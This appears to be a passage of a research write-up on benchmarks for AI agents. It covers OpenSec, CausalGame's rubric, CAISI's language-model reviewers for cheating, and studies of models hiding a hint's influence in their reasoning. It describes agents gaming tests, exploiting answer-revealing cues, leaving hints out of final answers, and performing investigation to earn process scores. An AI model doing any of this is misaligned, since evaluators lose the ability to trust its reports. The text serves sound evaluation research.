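OpenSec's published descriptions don't settle whether the agent can, but they suggest that it sees some metadata about sources and trust. According to OpenSec's leaderboard, the tasks "require reasoning about trust tiers". Models were less willing to act in early versions that lacked realistic metadata of this kind, and OpenSec's developer concluded that an unrealistic environment would have hidden their tendency to act too soon. He gave no figures for this comparison, but if adding the metadata changed the models' behaviour, they must have seen some of it. They may have seen only the separate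 field that names each item's source.

OpenSec's code is public, so anyone running it can print a tool reply to check whether it includes the rating. If it does, the rating should be moved to the grading data, and the agent should instead see the observation behind it, for example that an email failed the check on its sender's address. Rerunning the models without the rating would then show how much their behaviour depended on it.

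### CausalGame's rubric

OpenSec's score depends only on the order of events. CausalGame tests whether the agent understood why its design worked. Chen and colleagues had language models score each session on a 16-point rubric. Causal reasoning is worth 11 points, for identifying the real mechanism, avoiding the false correlation and explaining the chain of causes. Experimental design and reflection are worth two points each, and the use of data is worth one.

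Only 5% to 7% of sessions earned credit for causal reasoning, depending on how strictly one counts. On each of the three causal criteria, 8% to 13% of sessions scored above zero. The 5% to 7% range probably counts only sessions that met all three criteria, which is how Chen and colleagues define causal reasoning in another analysis.

Agents that produced good designs didn't always explain them well. In the Deployment Zone Trap scenarios, only two sessions reached the top survival band, and both scored zero for causal reasoning. Survival and causal reasoning were more closely related in the Antenna Trap scenarios, where the average score on one causal criterion rose from 0.05 in the worst survival band to 0.42 in the best.

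The rubric seems to measure something that the test flights don't. Among sessions whose test drones survived 75% to 85% of the time, those that earned credit for causal reasoning did 3 points better in the final flight than in testing. The others did 4.5 points worse, which suggests that some had tuned their designs to chance results in small samples. The other three parts of the rubric did not separate the sessions this way. Few sessions earned the causal reasoning credit, though, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

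The judges are a weak point. Chen and colleagues used three models as judges and measured their agreement with an intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.61 to 0.64 for the causal criteria, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 for the other parts of the rubric. These figures apply to the average of the three judges' scores. Using the standard conversion formula, the reliability of a single judge on the causal criteria would be about 0.34 to 0.37.

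Chen and colleagues attribute the low correlation to the large number of zeros, since a few disagreements lower the correlation a lot when nearly all sessions get the same score. That is fair, but the disagreements are then about the few sessions that may have shown some understanding, which readers most want to identify. Even when the models agree, a human expert might disagree with them.

Successful agents can score lower on the rubric. In the Antenna Trap, the average reflection score fell from 0.50 in the worst survival band to 0.09 in the best. Chen and colleagues explain that successful agents lost fewer drones, so they had few concrete failures to reflect on.

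Chen and colleagues also ran a check that needs no judge. They looked at the record of which designs the agents tried in 504 Antenna Trap sessions. In 9.7% of sessions, the agent found a good antenna setting (5 or below) and then submitted a bad one (10 or above). In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 70% survival with the antenna at 5 and still submitted 10. This is good evidence that the agent hadn't understood its own result.

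### CAISI's transcript review

Most benchmarks don't have designs that a program can compare this easily, so someone has to read the transcripts. CAISI had too many to read by hand, so it built a system that uses language models as reviewers (CAISI, 2025). Each reviewer gets the full transcript, the original score, information about the intended solution and a rubric written for that benchmark. The rubric lists known ways to cheat and has a general category for any others. For each category that applies, the reviewer returns a score, a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. Three models review each transcript, and CAISI reports cases where their average confidence is at least 5.

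CAISI found several changes that made the reviewers more reliable:

- Solution write-ups helped a lot. Without them, reviewers often flagged legitimate solutions to hacking puzzles, which hide their answers in many different ways.
- Reviewers had trouble telling from the transcript whether the agent had succeeded, so CAISI gave them the result.
- Concrete examples of what to flag worked best alongside examples of what not to flag.
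- Cases where the reviewers disagreed showed which rules were unclear.
- Clearer task rules for the agent also reduced false alarms from the reviewers.

CAISI first told its reviewers to flag cases broadly, for example any successful solution that differed from the intended one. People then read the flagged cases and narrowed the rubric. Starting broadly makes sense because people can discard false alarms but won't see cases that the reviewers missed. People confirmed every successful case of cheating that CAISI reported, but CAISI warns that the system may have missed others. It doesn't give error rates for the reviewers.

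The same system could look for self-labelling cues, but only with a suitable rubric. A reviewer looking for cheating has no reason to flag an agent that reads an alert and believes it. For batch-7, the rubric could require a flag when the agent closes the alert without opening any record about the machine, but not when it closes the alert after checking the schedule and the CPU history.

### Evidence that the agent fetched but didn't use

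An agent can open the job schedule, ignore its contents and close the alert anyway. Any check on the order of events would still count that decision as justified.

OpenSec's later results show that an agent can look at the evidence before acting and still act wrongly. When OpenSec's developer extended the test to eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest evidence-gated action rates, at 72.2% and 62.6%, meaning they looked before acting more often than the others. They also contained the wrong things most often, Sonnet in 92.5% of episodes and Opus in 97.5%. They may have misread the evidence, or just taken more actions of every kind.

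The matched batch-7 scenarios, one with the nightly report and one with a runaway process, are a better test of whether the agent used what it fetched. If the agent opens the schedule and the CPU history in both scenarios and closes both alerts, the evidence did not change its decision.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to check whether a model's final answer follows from its reasoning. This can catch an agent that reports "harmless" even though its reasoning points to a real fault. But the reasoning and the answer can also agree because the agent took both from a label.

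*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when information flows from the prompt to the written reasoning and from there to the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, some information goes directly from the prompt to the answer, and the written reasoning may be a plausible story that the model didn't need. A label in an alert could affect the answer by either route. If an agent writes "the alert is labelled a false alarm, so I'll close it", its reasoning is faithful and the benchmark's author can spot the cue at once. The cue is harder to spot when the label sways the agent but the agent writes only about CPU graphs.

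In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) measured how often models acknowledge a hint that changed their answer. Each of 12 open-weight models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these in which the model acknowledged the hint's influence ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young also cites lower figures from earlier work, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

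How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. The rates were lowest for hints that worked through consistency (35.5%) and hints that appealed to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user (53.9%). Models must therefore have acknowledged hints placed in metadata, the type closest to a self-labelling cue, more than 53.9% of the time.

Where the reader looks makes an even bigger difference. In a keyword count, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers. He suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress any mention of it in the answer. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, anyone who reads only the agent's final answer will miss most of the hints the agent noticed.

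These rates are rough, since three methods of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 points apart. The models were also answering multiple-choice questions, with no tools and nothing to investigate. An agent that discusses each tool reply as it works may disclose more.

Young also cites Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles with hints and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An accurate "false alarm" label is a helpful hint, so if agents behave similarly, their reasoning will mostly not mention the cues that inflate scores. This result comes from one model that is now old, but it is a good reason not to treat silence about cues as evidence that a scenario has none.

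### Experts who skip steps

Scoring the process can also be unfair to a skilled agent. An engineer who has worked with batch-7 for years might look at the clock, check that the nightly report is in the schedule and close the alert. This engineer would lose points under a rubric that also requires checking the CPU history and the dependent services.

Agents that take more steps don't reliably do better work. In ALERT-BENCH, the most accurate of the five common agent designs made at most three tool calls. But OpenSec's leaderboard breaks ties in favour of the agent that waits longer before its first containment, even though waiting gives the attacker time to reach the data.

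CausalGame's analysis of designs has a related problem. Chen and colleagues describe a failure they call component lock-in, where an agent tries no more than two values for at least one of the seven components. They found it in 74.4% of sessions. But a careful experimenter also holds most components fixed while changing one, to isolate a cause. An agent that suspected the antenna from the start and tested only that would show the same pattern as one that never thought to vary anything else.

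The fairest rule is to require that the agent find the necessary evidence, however it does so. For batch-7, the agent needs at least one observation that distinguishes the harmless version from its twin. If the schedule alone distinguishes them, reading the schedule is enough.

### Adding process scores to a repaired scenario

Matched scenarios catch an agent that always gives the same answer, because it fails one half of every pair. They are worse at catching lucky guesses, since an agent that flips a coin gets both halves right in about a quarter of pairs, or 5 out of 20. Checking the record for those five pairs would reveal that the agent never fetched anything relevant.

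The record can also help an author find cues that remain after the repair. If several models reach correct verdicts without relevant evidence in the same few scenarios, something in those scenarios is probably giving the answer away. CAISI saw this kind of clustering in CVE-Bench, where several models found unintended solutions to the same few tasks. If such verdicts are scattered across the benchmark, they may be guesses.

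Checking the record doesn't correct for a label that is still in the environment. If an agent opened the job schedule only because the alert mentioned a scheduled job, and then cited the start time in its report, it would pass the checks on evidence and on facts.

Benchmarks should therefore report process scores separately from the verdict score. A combined score would hide whether an agent reached the wrong verdict or reached the right one with little investigation, and it would give developers a reason to train agents to look as if they are investigating. OpenSec's developer has proposed rewarding evidence-gated actions in training, because a small model trained without that reward still took a wrong action in 70% of episodes. The reward might teach the model to check evidence before acting, but it might also teach it to run one log query on every machine it has already decided to isolate.
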